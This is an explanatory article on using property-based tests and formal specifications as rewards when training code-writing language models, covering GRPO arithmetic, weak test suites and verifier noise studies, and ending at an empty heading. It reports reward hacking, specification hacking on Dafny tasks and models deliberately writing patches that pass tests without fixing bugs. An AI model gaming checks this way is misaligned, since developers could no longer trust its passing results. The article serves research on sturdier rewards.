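# Property-based tests and formal specifications as rewards for code-writing AI

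## How a check on code becomes a reward

Language models learn to write code in two broad stages. In the first, a model trains on a large body of text and code by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. In the second, called reinforcement learning, developers give the model programming tasks and score each answer it writes with a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This makes the model better at whatever earns the reward, which may not be the task the developers intended.

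The reward for code usually comes from running the program on a few inputs for which somebody has written down the right output. Wrong programs can pass that check. Software engineers have two main kinds of stricter check, both decades old. In property-based testing, a programmer states something that should hold for every valid input, and a tool tests it on many inputs it generates. In formal verification, the programmer states in logic what the program must do, and a machine checks a proof that the program does it on every permitted input. Engineers developed both to find people's mistakes. Using a check as a reward is more demanding, because training reinforces any program that passes, even a wrong one.

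### From a score to an update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on scores that a program computes. In the older alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns people's preferences and supplies the score. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes RLVR as replacing that second model with a deterministic checker, such as a test suite or a proof checker. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the company ran the model's code against predefined test cases and didn't use learned reward models in its mathematics, coding and logic training, because it had seen models learn to game them in large training runs.

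*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates ordinary testing with a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. It gives three example tests, each with a fixed input and its expected output: [1, 2, 3] must return [1, 2, 3], the empty list must return the empty list, and [3, 2, 2, 1] must return [1, 2, 2, 3]. Suppose a model writes eight programs, and each scores 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise. Three programs pass, but only two of them sort correctly. The third reverses the list if the first element is larger than the last, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. That is enough to pass all three tests, so it scores 1 even though it would return [1, 3, 2] unsorted.

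Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common way to turn such scores into an update. It compares each answer with the others in its group. If the G answers to one task earn rewards r₁ to r_G, answer i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Here the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each passing program therefore gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each failing program gets about −0.77. The exact figures depend on how an implementation computes the standard deviation, a dependence that *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside that calculation gives +1.21 and −0.72.

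All three passing programs receive the same advantage of +1.29, including the one that only reverses lists, because the formula uses nothing about the programs except their scores. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an answer is assigned that answer's advantage, so the faulty comparison of first and last elements becomes more likely by the same rule as a correct sorting loop. Two other terms restrain the update, but neither depends on whether the program is correct. A clip limits how much one step can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

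If the suite had included one more test, [1, 3, 2], two programs would have passed instead of three. Each correct program would have received +1.73, and the reversing program would have received −0.58.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantage for a pass or a failure depends only on q, the fraction of the group that passes, and *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) writes it in that form. The advantage is √((1 − q)/q) for a pass and −√(q/(1 − q)) for a failure. If seven of eight programs pass, each of those seven gets +0.38, but if only one passes, it gets +2.65. On hard tasks, where the model rarely writes a correct solution, a program that gets through a gap in the check may well be the only one in its group to pass, and it then receives the largest advantage the formula can give. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

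### Checks on a sorting function

Example tests are easy to write and quick to run, but they check only the inputs they contain. Even a program that returns its input unchanged passes two of the three tests above. Wilf and colleagues warn that a model training on such tests can learn to optimise for passing them instead of solving the task.

A property replaces the expected outputs with a statement that should hold for every valid input. For sorting, the obvious property is that no element of the output is larger than the one after it. The reversing program fails this check on the input [1, 3, 2]. But a program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no elements in the wrong order. That program is one line long and earns the full reward on every input, so GRPO would reinforce it as strongly as a real sort.

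The fix is to also require that the output contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. *Loop invariants* (2012), a survey of how people prove standard algorithms correct, specifies sorting this way. A test that ignores the counts can pass an incorrect program. The front page of Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python, has a sorting test that compares the set of elements in the input with the set in the output and then checks the order. A set ignores repeats, so a program that turns [3, 2, 2, 1] into [1, 2, 3] passes.

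That test has a second gap, which counting elements would not close. A Python function can modify the list it receives, and the test compares elements after the call. A program that empties the input list and returns an empty list satisfies both conditions, because the two sets are both empty and nothing is out of order. The version in *Loop invariants* avoids this by comparing the result with the array as it was before the call. A Python test has to save a copy first. The two-line example on the front page is meant to teach beginners the library, and it does that well, but as a reward it would have at least these two gaps.

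With the counts and the saved copy in place, each list of whole numbers has exactly one acceptable output, so the property is as strict as an answer key for every possible list, without anyone having to work out the answers. Few tasks have a property that determines the output so completely. Hypothesis's developers write that choosing the property is often the hardest part of the method, for AI models as well as for programmers. The library's introductory guide includes suggestions for finding properties, such as round trips, where encoding a piece of data and then decoding it should return the original.

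An oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct, such as an answer key, a property or a person. A second program can also serve as an oracle. The same guide tests a hand-written sort by comparing its results with those of Python's built-in sort. This is differential testing, which runs two programs on the same inputs and treats any disagreement as evidence of a bug. It requires a second program that can be trusted, and it misses mistakes that both programs share. Fuzzing doesn't need a second program. A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, or on mutated copies of earlier ones, and in its simplest form only checks for crashes. This is useful because crashes in real software are often serious, but it would not work as the only reward for a sorting task, because a program that always returns an empty list never crashes.

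### What generated inputs can miss

Testing a property requires inputs. Modern property-based testing began with *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), which introduced a tool of the same name for the programming language Haskell. The tool generates random inputs, 100 for each property by default, and prints a counterexample when a property fails. The paper includes a deliberately false law about reversing two joined lists, which fails on the first test with the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. *Hypothesis 1.0 is out* (MacIver, 2015) announced a Python library based on QuickCheck that also defaults to 100 inputs and reports failures as simple, readable examples.

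How much 100 inputs can find is a matter of arithmetic. If a random input triggers a bug with probability p, then k independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one of them finds it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Inputs that trigger the bug | 3 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27% | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 9.5% | 63% |
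| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 1% |
| one particular 64-bit value | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Three random inputs will almost certainly miss a bug that one input in a thousand triggers. A thousand inputs will more likely than not find it, and about 4,600 will find it with 99% probability. In the last row, only one of the 2^64 possible 64-bit values (about 18 billion billion) triggers the bug. A machine that tried a billion random values every second for a year would have about a 0.2% chance of finding it.

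In training, these figures become average rewards. A program with a bug that affects one in a thousand inputs passes 100 fresh random inputs about 90% of the time, so its reward averages about 0.90 over many attempts, compared with 1 for a correct program. This difference favours the correct program, but it is small enough that other factors can outweigh it, for instance if the correct program is harder to write and the model's attempts at it often fail.

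The probability p depends as much on the generator as on the bug. Claessen and Hughes show this with a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. Their tool generated random lists and discarded those that were not in order, which left mostly very short ones, since a list with fewer than two elements is always in order. In one run, 43% of the tests inserted into an empty list. In another, only 19 of 100 used a list with more than one element, and they remark that it is easy to write a faulty insertion that works on lists of at most one element. They solved the problem by writing a generator that produces ordered lists directly. Whoever builds a reward out of a property therefore has to get both the property and the inputs right, and a report of "100 tests passed" gives little sign of a mistake in the inputs. The formula can also underestimate the chance of finding a bug, because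 Hypothesis tries edge cases on purpose, so an empty list or a zero comes up far more often than it would under uniform sampling.

### Postconditions and proofs

A proof that a program is correct does not depend on which inputs are tested. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare built on work by Robert Floyd and proposed the notation P{Q}R, which means that if the assertion P is true before the program Q starts, the assertion R will be true when Q finishes. The precondition P describes the inputs the program has to handle, and the postcondition R describes an acceptable result. Together they form a formal specification. Hoare also gave rules for deriving such statements from the text of a program, without running it.

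The example in that paper divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. It translates easily into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which is a tool that checks proofs about programs:

```
method Divide(x: nat, y: nat) returns (q: nat, r: nat)
  requires y > 0
  ensures x == q * y + r && r < y
{
  q, r := 0, x;
  while r >= y
    invariant x == q * y + r
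  {
    q, r := q + 1, r - y;
  }
}
```

The type `nat` stands for whole numbers from zero upward. The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. A verifier cannot check the loop pass by pass, because the number of passes depends on x and y and has no upper limit. It relies instead on the loop `invariant`, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass, which reduces any number of passes to a single step of reasoning.

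Dafny turns the method into a set of logical conditions and passes them to an automated solver. The invariant must hold at the start, when q = 0 and r = x, and it does because x = 0 · y + x. Each pass through the loop must preserve it, and does, because adding 1 to q adds y to the right-hand side and subtracting y from r removes it. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y, which together with the invariant is exactly the postcondition. The loop must also stop, and it does because r shrinks by at least 1 on every pass. For each condition, the solver treats x, y, q and r as unknowns and looks for values that would make the condition false. If it shows that none exist, it has proved the condition for all inputs.

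Suppose the method also had a branch that returned q = 0 and r = 0 whenever x equaled one particular 64-bit number. Random testing would almost never try that number, but the solver gets it from the branch condition. Under that condition, the postcondition reduces to the statement that the number equals zero, which is false, so the proof fails.

The precondition also matters. Hoare's version had none, and its loop runs forever if y is zero. His proof is still valid because the notation P{Q}R describes the result only if the program finishes, but he called what he had proved necessary, not sufficient, for correctness. Dafny requires a proof that the loop ends, so it rejects the method without `requires y > 0`. Property-based tests have preconditions too, usually inside the generator. When the Hypothesis guide extends its sorting test from whole numbers to decimals, the test fails on the list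 [1.0, nan, 0]. The value `nan`, "not a number", marks an undefined result and can't be ordered, so the guide stops generating it.

For sorting, the postcondition is the same property as before, but a proof replaces the tests on generated inputs. In Dafny, one line requires `a[i] <= a[j]` for all positions i < j. Another, `multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))`, requires the same elements with the same counts as before the call. A multiset is a set that keeps track of repeats. Verus does a similar job for Rust and passes its conditions to a solver called Z3 (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026, *Verus-SpecGym*). In Lean, the user or the model does more of the work by writing out the steps of the proof for the machine to check.

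A correct program can fail verification. Without its invariant, `Divide` still divides correctly, but Dafny can no longer prove its postcondition. A solver can also run out of time on a true condition. If the reward is 1 for a verified program and 0 for any other, a correct program that fails verification scores the same as a wrong one, and if others in its group verify, GRPO makes the model less likely to produce it. For this reason, Wilf and colleagues chose a different training method, which learns only from programs that verify and does not penalise the rest. A model trained with a verifier therefore has to learn to write both the program and the annotations the solver needs to verify it.

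A person reading the code can object to problems that the written conditions don't cover. The hand-written sort in the Hypothesis guide repeatedly finds the smallest element, appends it to a new list and deletes it from the old one. Its output is correct and passes the test. A reviewer would notice that the function empties the caller's list, which the test can't reveal because the function gets a copy, and that its running time grows with the square of the list's length. Someone could add a condition for either problem, but would have to think of it first.

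People cannot do this inside a training loop. To train R1-Zero, the first version of R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. At a minute each, reading them would take one person about 44 working years. Human judgement can enter through a learned reward model instead, but with the weakness DeepSeek had observed. The company did use such models for general helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

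### Meeting the specification and meaning it

A verifier can establish whether a program meets its specification, but not whether the specification matches what its author wanted, because the author's intention is not among the verifier's inputs. According to the official Dafny guide, the tool proves that code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!" Hoare made the same reservation in 1969. He held that what matters most about a program is whether it does what its user intended, and he offered proof only for cases where someone can state those intentions rigorously.

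Researchers often discuss the second question in terms of "sound" and "complete" specifications, but they disagree on which is which. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts nothing that the task forbids, while *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it sound if it accepts everything that the given program does. The postcondition `true`, which any result satisfies, is therefore complete but unsound by the first definition and sound but incomplete by the second.

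A specification is too weak if it accepts behaviour its author would call wrong, too strong if it rejects behaviour its author would call right, and faithful if it accepts exactly what its author intended. These terms also apply to properties and sets of example tests. For sorting, the property "the output is in order" is too weak, while "each element is strictly smaller than the next" is too strong because no correct sort of [3, 2, 2, 1] satisfies it.

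A specification that is too weak produces false positives, wrong programs that earn the reward, and GRPO reinforces them. One that is too strong produces false negatives, correct programs that do not earn it. If all eight programs in a group fail as a result, there is no update, and the developers have only wasted a task. A specification with both faults is worse. For example, suppose a specification for sorting requires strict order and also uses the comparison of sets from the Hypothesis front page. On any list with repeats, every correct sort fails, and a program that sorts the list but drops duplicates passes. GRPO would then push the model away from sorting correctly and towards deleting data.

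A precondition, by contrast, lets wrong programs through when it is too strong, meaning that it excludes inputs the task allows. This happens because the specification doesn't restrict what a program does on inputs outside its precondition. Tan mentions the extreme case of adding `requires a.Length == 0` to a method that should sort an array. A method that does nothing then verifies, since an empty array is already sorted. Specification hacking means earning the reward by meeting the letter of a flawed specification without doing the intended task. Tan found a model doing this in a training run on Dafny programs.

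## Training on three example tests or on a hundred

Example tests have gaps of the same kind, and developers usually train on them anyway. To measure the effect of these gaps, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same models twice on the same tasks and changed only the tests that determined the reward. The tasks came from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a collection of short exercises with about three example tests each. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more tests per exercise. Half of the runs rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other half for passing the extra ones. Because the extra tests replaced the originals, a program could earn a reward while failing the original tests, but only 1.25% of the rewards from the extra tests went to such programs.

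Each run used GRPO on 250 training tasks for 400 steps, with eight programs per group. Zhang tested each reward with five random seeds, first on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and then on two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, stating in advance that a loss of 1.5 percentage points on tasks outside the training set would count as harm.

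### What the weak tests rewarded

When the Qwen model trained on the original tests, about 58.8% of its programs earned the reward. Of all its programs, 50.0% also passed the extra tests and 8.8% passed only the original ones. When it trained on the extra tests, 50.4% earned the reward. The original tests therefore inflated the reward rate by 8.37 percentage points.

The inflation had no visible effect on what the models could do after training. On 292 held-out tasks, with both groups scored using extra tests, the models that had trained on the extra tests were ahead by 0.20 points. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin. This is only somewhat reassuring, because training improved the models by only about 2 points on these tasks under either reward, which left little room for a large difference between the two. A loss of 0.75 points would be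 about a third of that improvement.

Zhang uses the term "false positives" for the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. "Disputed" would be a safer word, because machine-generated tests have bugs too. After classifying all 2,821 under written rules, Zhang judged 47.57% truly wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The wrong programs are about 7% of all the programs that earned the reward. For the other two models, the shares of disputed programs judged wrong were 45% and 63%, though the audit behind the 63% was the least thorough.

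Many of the remaining programs failed because the extra tests themselves were faulty. One exercise asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string, and 48 of its 102 extra tests have wrong expected outputs because the reference solution that produced them has a bug. For "Aaa" the expected answer is 0 when it should be 1, so a correct program fails. Another exercise specifies whole numbers, but three of its extra inputs are decimals, which crash programs that follow the instructions. As Zhang found more defects, the share of programs judged truly wrong fell from 68.84% to 47.57%. Trusting the larger set of tests would have meant counting about twice as many wrong programs as there were.

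Developers could have located most of the false rewards before training. An audit in the experiment drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what fraction of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. The tasks ranked in much the same order by this fraction as by the share of their reward that later went to disputed programs (the rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order). On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

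Auditing 250 tasks requires 4,000 programs and no training. But it takes little work only for someone who already has the extra tests, and that person could train on them directly. The audit is probably most useful for finding which sets of tests are worth repairing, since the 18 worst accounted for about half of the disputed rewards.

### Errors the models already made

The disputed programs made up 14.5% of the Qwen model's rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to distinguish from no trend. Zhang infers that the weak tests selected errors the models were already making, and that training did not teach the models to exploit the tests.

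The best evidence for this comes from the untrained models. Zhang picked out 11 persistent errors, each with a characteristic wrong output, and sampled the untrained models on the same tasks. For 9 of the 11, the untrained models' disputed programs produced that output at least as often as the trained models' did (for 7, if the three models' results are pooled). The trained models did not converge on a trick either. For the largest of these errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. Agents that tamper with tests or hard-code answers are a separate problem.

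GRPO explains part of this. It gives all passing programs in a group the same advantage, so the update favours wrong programs without also favouring correct ones only if every passing program in the group is wrong. With the Qwen model, all the passing programs were disputed in 11.9% of the groups that had at least one passing program, which is enough to matter in training the model toward wrong programs.

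That push may have had so little effect for a simpler reason, which is that each task came up too rarely. The published counts imply 16 programs per step, or two tasks, so each of the 250 tasks came up only about three times in a run. A wrong program therefore had little chance to become the model's usual answer. Zhang later trained the two smaller models for 800 steps and again found no growth, but each task still came up only about six times. For the Llama model, the test would also have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

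### Random errors and repeated errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) had already argued that rewards don't have to be perfect. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and deliberately corrupted the reward. Each time a task came up, they made a new random draw and, with probability p, reversed every test result in a group, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, reports a loss of less than 2 points at up to 15% noise. In the latest figures from Plesner and colleagues, scores stayed within 1 point of the noise-free result at up to 20% noise and within about 2 points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

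The arithmetic shows why this is possible. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage A, so the average advantage is

(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

At p = 15% this is 0.7A, so the updates still point the right way on average, at 70% of their strength. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) extends the idea to checkers that make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. Its theory depends on J, the fraction of correct programs that earn the reward minus the fraction of wrong programs that earn it. It predicts that learning still moves in the right direction despite random errors as long as J is above zero. With 15% noise in both directions, J is 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.7 again.

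Random noise does more damage when it reverses results for individual programs or tests than when it reverses them for whole groups. Gupta and Joshi found that 10% noise of the first kind lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Reversing a whole group's results only flips the signs of its advantages, whereas changing one program's reward alters its rank relative to the rest of the group.

A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors aren't random. In the sorting example's group of eight, a correct checker would give the list-reversing function an advantage of −0.58. Flipping the whole group's results together 15% of the time would shrink this to −0.40 on average, so training would still discourage the function. The three weak tests give it +1.29 every time that group comes up, so repetition doesn't change the sign.

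*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises this objection to studies of random noise, noting that checkers used in practice are typically deterministic. Plesner and colleagues concede that their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, a task where the right answer is always known, and built specific faults into the checker. The table gives their results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on new problems.

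| What the faulty checker accepted besides correct answers | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% |
| 20% of wrong answers, at random | 84.0% |
| 50% of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| Any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the model's score by 3.4 points, while accepting every response with the word "python" destroyed its skill almost completely. The model learned to write Python-like code and make up the output instead of doing its usual working, and this is a much worse way of doing sums. When the rewarded word was "certainly", the model still did its ordinary working, so it kept much of its skill but stopped improving early. When "python" triggered the false reward only half the time, the model didn't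 exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a correct checker.

The errors in MBPP's tests were just as persistent, but training did not collapse. This is probably because the word "python" earned the reward on every arithmetic problem, while each gap in MBPP lets through particular wrong programs on one task. Egashira and colleagues generated 256 responses per step, and any of them could earn the arithmetic reward by using that word. A faulty function for counting capital letters, by contrast, doesn't help with the next MBPP task. Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction across the studies they survey, where the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find the error and repeat it. The model's behavior before training also matters. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during the arithmetic runs, so the fault had no effect on it.

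### Building better example tests

If weak tests are the problem, developers could write better ones instead of turning to properties and specifications. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), an unrelated team, present one method for doing this, RobustTests, in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*. A language model first writes programs that pass some, but not all, of a problem's existing tests. The model then writes new tests designed to make at least one of these programs fail. A separate validator program discards inputs that break the problem's rules, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. Finally, the method groups tests that catch the same faulty programs and picks a varied selection.

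The team trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on about 3,300 competition problems. Trained with the problems' existing tests, the model scored 65.41 on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated programming benchmark. Trained with RobustTests, it scored 68.39. Part of the gain came from giving a small amount of partial credit to programs that pass some of the tests. With an all-or-nothing reward, the model trained with the new tests scored 67.84, so the tests account for 2.43 of the 2.98 points. Both test sets had about 40 tests per problem, so this improvement came from choosing better tests rather than adding more. These are single scores without error ranges, and some of the difference may be chance.

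RobustTests requires a correct solution to every problem. Programming competition archives contain such solutions, but a developer who wants a model to write something new doesn't have one. Checking a property would not require a reference solution.

The other difficulty is that some generated tests are faulty. The validator rejected about 30% of them, and the team inspected the rest by hand and found that about 10% were also invalid. Under an all-or-nothing reward, one invalid test can be enough to fail every correct program, so the team added partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports the same trade-off between catching wrong programs and failing correct ones. Generated tests removed many false positives on some problems with almost no downside, but on another problem they caught a wrong program only by using inputs that took so long to process that most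 correct solutions ran out of time.

### Larger models and longer runs

A model with 1.5 billion parameters can exploit only the gaps in tests that its ordinary mistakes happen to fall into, but a more capable model can find others. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured how often language models could write a patch that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the real fix. It used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported bugs in real software projects. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. These were deliberate attacks, not the result of training, but they suggest that an audit using a small model's ordinary mistakes, like the one on MBPP, would miss many of the gaps a large model could exploit.

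Training experiments with somewhat larger models have given conflicting results on whether stronger tests help. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to fix bugs in real projects. About a quarter of the patches that passed the tests were wrong, but adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference on held-out tasks. Removing or repairing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes raised scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks. In this setting, rejecting correct fixes seems to have done more harm than accepting wrong ones.

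In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a different result with a 4-billion-parameter agent. Nearly a third of the tasks they checked gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch. Strengthening the weak tests improved the agent's results on held-out tasks, even though it appeared to master fewer of its training tasks. They ran each comparison only once, while the team with the 9-billion-parameter agent used three seeds, so the conflict may be partly noise.

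The models in these experiments are far smaller than the leading models and were trained for far less time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models trained in this literature rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues repeated their arithmetic experiment at that size, for 250 steps. Random errors again only slowed learning, and the "python" fault again caused a collapse, so size alone doesn't protect a model from a persistent error.

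## Property-Generated Solver: property violations as feedback to a model

Properties can check programs even for tasks that have no reference solution. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this in the Property-Generated Solver, a system that checks a model's program against properties and shows the model a failure so that it can try again.

Property-Generated Solver uses property violations as feedback at inference time, not as a training reward. The model's weights don't change, so it doesn't improve from one task to the next. The results still matter for training, because properties used as a reward would also have to accept correct programs and reject wrong ones.

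### From the task text to a failing input

The system uses a language model in two roles, though a different model can fill each one. The Generator writes the program, and the Tester looks for faults in it. Both have access to the task description and public tests. Hidden tests determine the final score. Each round has five steps.

1. The Tester reads the task description and proposes five properties.
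2. It turns each property into code, usually an assertion, which is a line that stops the program with an error if a condition is false.
3. The system compares the properties with the public tests and discards any that a known correct answer violates.
4. The Tester writes 64 inputs designed to break the properties. He and colleagues use a model for this because they consider random inputs too shallow for many tasks.
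5. The system inserts the assertions into the program and runs it on all the inputs. From those that break a property, it picks the one with the fewest tokens and gives the Generator that input, the program's output and the broken property.

The Generator then rewrites the program. The loop ends when the program passes every check or after five attempts.

Suppose a program that should list a number's prime factors lists each prime only once. For the input 4, it returns [2]. This violates the property "the factors multiply to the input", and it is easy to tell that a factor is missing. The input 3,600 violates the same property, but the error is harder to identify from the output [2, 3, 5].

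The filter in step 3 removes only properties that are too strong. A property that is too weak, such as "the output is a list", holds for every correct answer, so the filter keeps it.

### Two descriptions of the same failure

Before building the full system, He and colleagues ran a pilot study on what makes feedback useful. When a program failed a public test, they gave the model one chance to repair it. The feedback either listed the input, expected output and actual output, or described the same failure as a broken property. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, the success rate was 28.1% before any repair. It rose to 32.0% with the first kind of feedback and to 36.2% with the second, roughly twice the gain.

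Their explanation is that a general rule leads the model to fix the cause of the bug, whereas a single mismatch leads it to patch only that case. But a property also contains some analysis of the task that the mismatch lacks, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of that extra information from the benefit of the wording.

The pilot study also compared failing inputs of different sizes by showing the model the smallest, median or largest from a pool collected for each bug. The smallest worked best on every benchmark. Averaged over three models, the input with the fewest tokens raised scores on easy LiveCodeBench problems by 13.2 points, compared with 10.2 for the median and 9.1 for the largest. On hard problems, the gains were 4.0, 3.3 and 2.2 points. The measure of size made less difference. On hard problems, choosing the input that ran fastest raised scores by 3.8 points, and choosing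 the one that executed the fewest lines of code raised them by 3.7.

### Benchmark results

The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short functions, while LiveCodeBench and CodeContests contain competition problems. The rival methods also let the model revise its program up to five times, mostly using test results.

| Benchmark | No feedback | Best rival method | Property-Generated Solver |
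|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 93.3% | 96.3% | 97.6% |
| MBPP | 73.8% | 84.4% | 87.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.4% | 73.6% | 76.5% |
| CodeContests | 38.1% | 45.8% | 49.7% |

On LiveCodeBench, the system gained 12.1 points and the best rival, Self-Edit, gained 9.2, so most of the improvement over no feedback is available without properties. The system's bug-fix rate on this benchmark is 1.3 times Self-Edit's, below the 1.4 to 1.6 times that He and colleagues claim over the strongest debugging methods. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in real projects, the system raised this model's score from 34.4% to 37.3% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 65.5% to 70.2%.

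Among LiveCodeBench problems that the model first got wrong, feedback from ordinary testing led to a correct program 17.4% of the time. Feedback from the hidden tests, which no real user would have, raised this to 40.8%. The Property-Generated Solver reached 34.0% without access to them.

The team also added the system's parts one at a time on LiveCodeBench. The score rose from 64.4% to 67.2% when the model was shown the smallest failing input, to 68.5% with properties added, to 71.6% when those properties were filtered against the public tests, and to 76.5% when the loop was repeated. Unfiltered properties added only 1.3 points, less than half of the 3.1 points that filtering then added. Some of the 2.8 points credited to small inputs may come from having any feedback, because the starting score, which the team labels as ordinary test feedback, equals the model's score with no feedback at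 all.

### When checking is easier than solving

The system assumes that stating a correct property is easier than computing a correct output. To test this, He and colleagues had the same DeepSeek model try to solve 100 LiveCodeBench problems and write a check for each that distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. The model solved 63.0% of the problems and wrote a working check for 87.0%, or 93.0% after filtering. It solved 11 of the 34 hard problems and wrote a working check for 26 of them.

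The score for solutions is stricter than the score for checks, because a solution has to pass every hidden test, while a check only has to reject the incorrect solutions the team tried it on. The check might still accept other wrong programs.

More direct support for the idea comes from Qwen2.5-Coder, a weaker model that solves only 31.8% of LiveCodeBench on its own. As the Tester for the DeepSeek model, it helped raise that model's score from 64.4% to 74.9%, almost as much as when the DeepSeek model tested its own programs. Repeated attempts and public tests account for some of this gain, but a poor solver evidently wrote useful checks.

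The checks also missed about half of the wrong answers. Before any repairs, 25.3% of the DeepSeek model's programs ran normally but gave wrong answers, and 12.6% still did with the assertions inserted. The assertions did not appear to reject correct programs, since the pass rate stayed at 64.4%. If the assertions alone had determined the reward, about one in six rewarded programs would have been wrong (12.6% out of the 77.0% that passed the assertions).

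Whether a check can be both simple and complete depends on the task. Factorisation is close to ideal. He and colleagues give the one-line check `math.prod(factors) == N`, which multiplies the factors and compares the product with the original number. This check is too weak by itself, because it accepts a program that returns [12] for 12. Also requiring every factor to be prime makes it complete, since a whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, apart from the order. For a large number, multiplying the factors and testing that each is prime takes far less computation than finding them.

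One of their case studies is close to the opposite extreme. In a ball-passing game, each numbered player always passes to the same person. The score is the sum of the numbers of everyone who holds the ball over k passes, and the program must find the highest score that any starting player can give. The answer is a single number, and nothing about it shows that it is the maximum. The only complete property is that it equals the maximum, and checking that requires solving the problem.

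The Tester did more or less that. It required that totals not be negative, and it also wrote a simulation that follows the ball pass by pass and required the program to agree with it for up to 100 passes. This is differential testing, with the simulation as the oracle. With three players and four passes, the simulation gave a total of 4 for one starting player where the program had computed 5. The model then abandoned its faulty shortcut and wrote a correct program by a different method. Checking was easier than solving only because a slow solution is easier to write than a fast one. A program that went wrong only above 100 passes would still have satisfied the property.

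Without a second solution, the Tester may produce only weak properties. In another case study, the task is to find the lowest cost of making all the characters in a binary string equal, where each move flips a stretch of characters at either end. The Tester required the cost to be zero for a uniform string and positive for any other. A program that returned 0 for uniform strings and 1 for all others would satisfy this, although the correct answer for "0011" is 2.

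The assertion that failed required an intermediate value in the program to be finite. It failed on "0011", but tracing the program by hand shows that the program correctly returns 2 on that input. The program does have a bug, and it returns 11 instead of 9 on "010101". The assertion was good enough as feedback, because it led the model to reconsider and write a correct program. It would be too strict as a reward, since a correct program can hold an infinite value in a variable that doesn't affect its answer. The filter is little help with such assertions, because the public tests record only inputs and outputs.

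### A training run rewarded by properties

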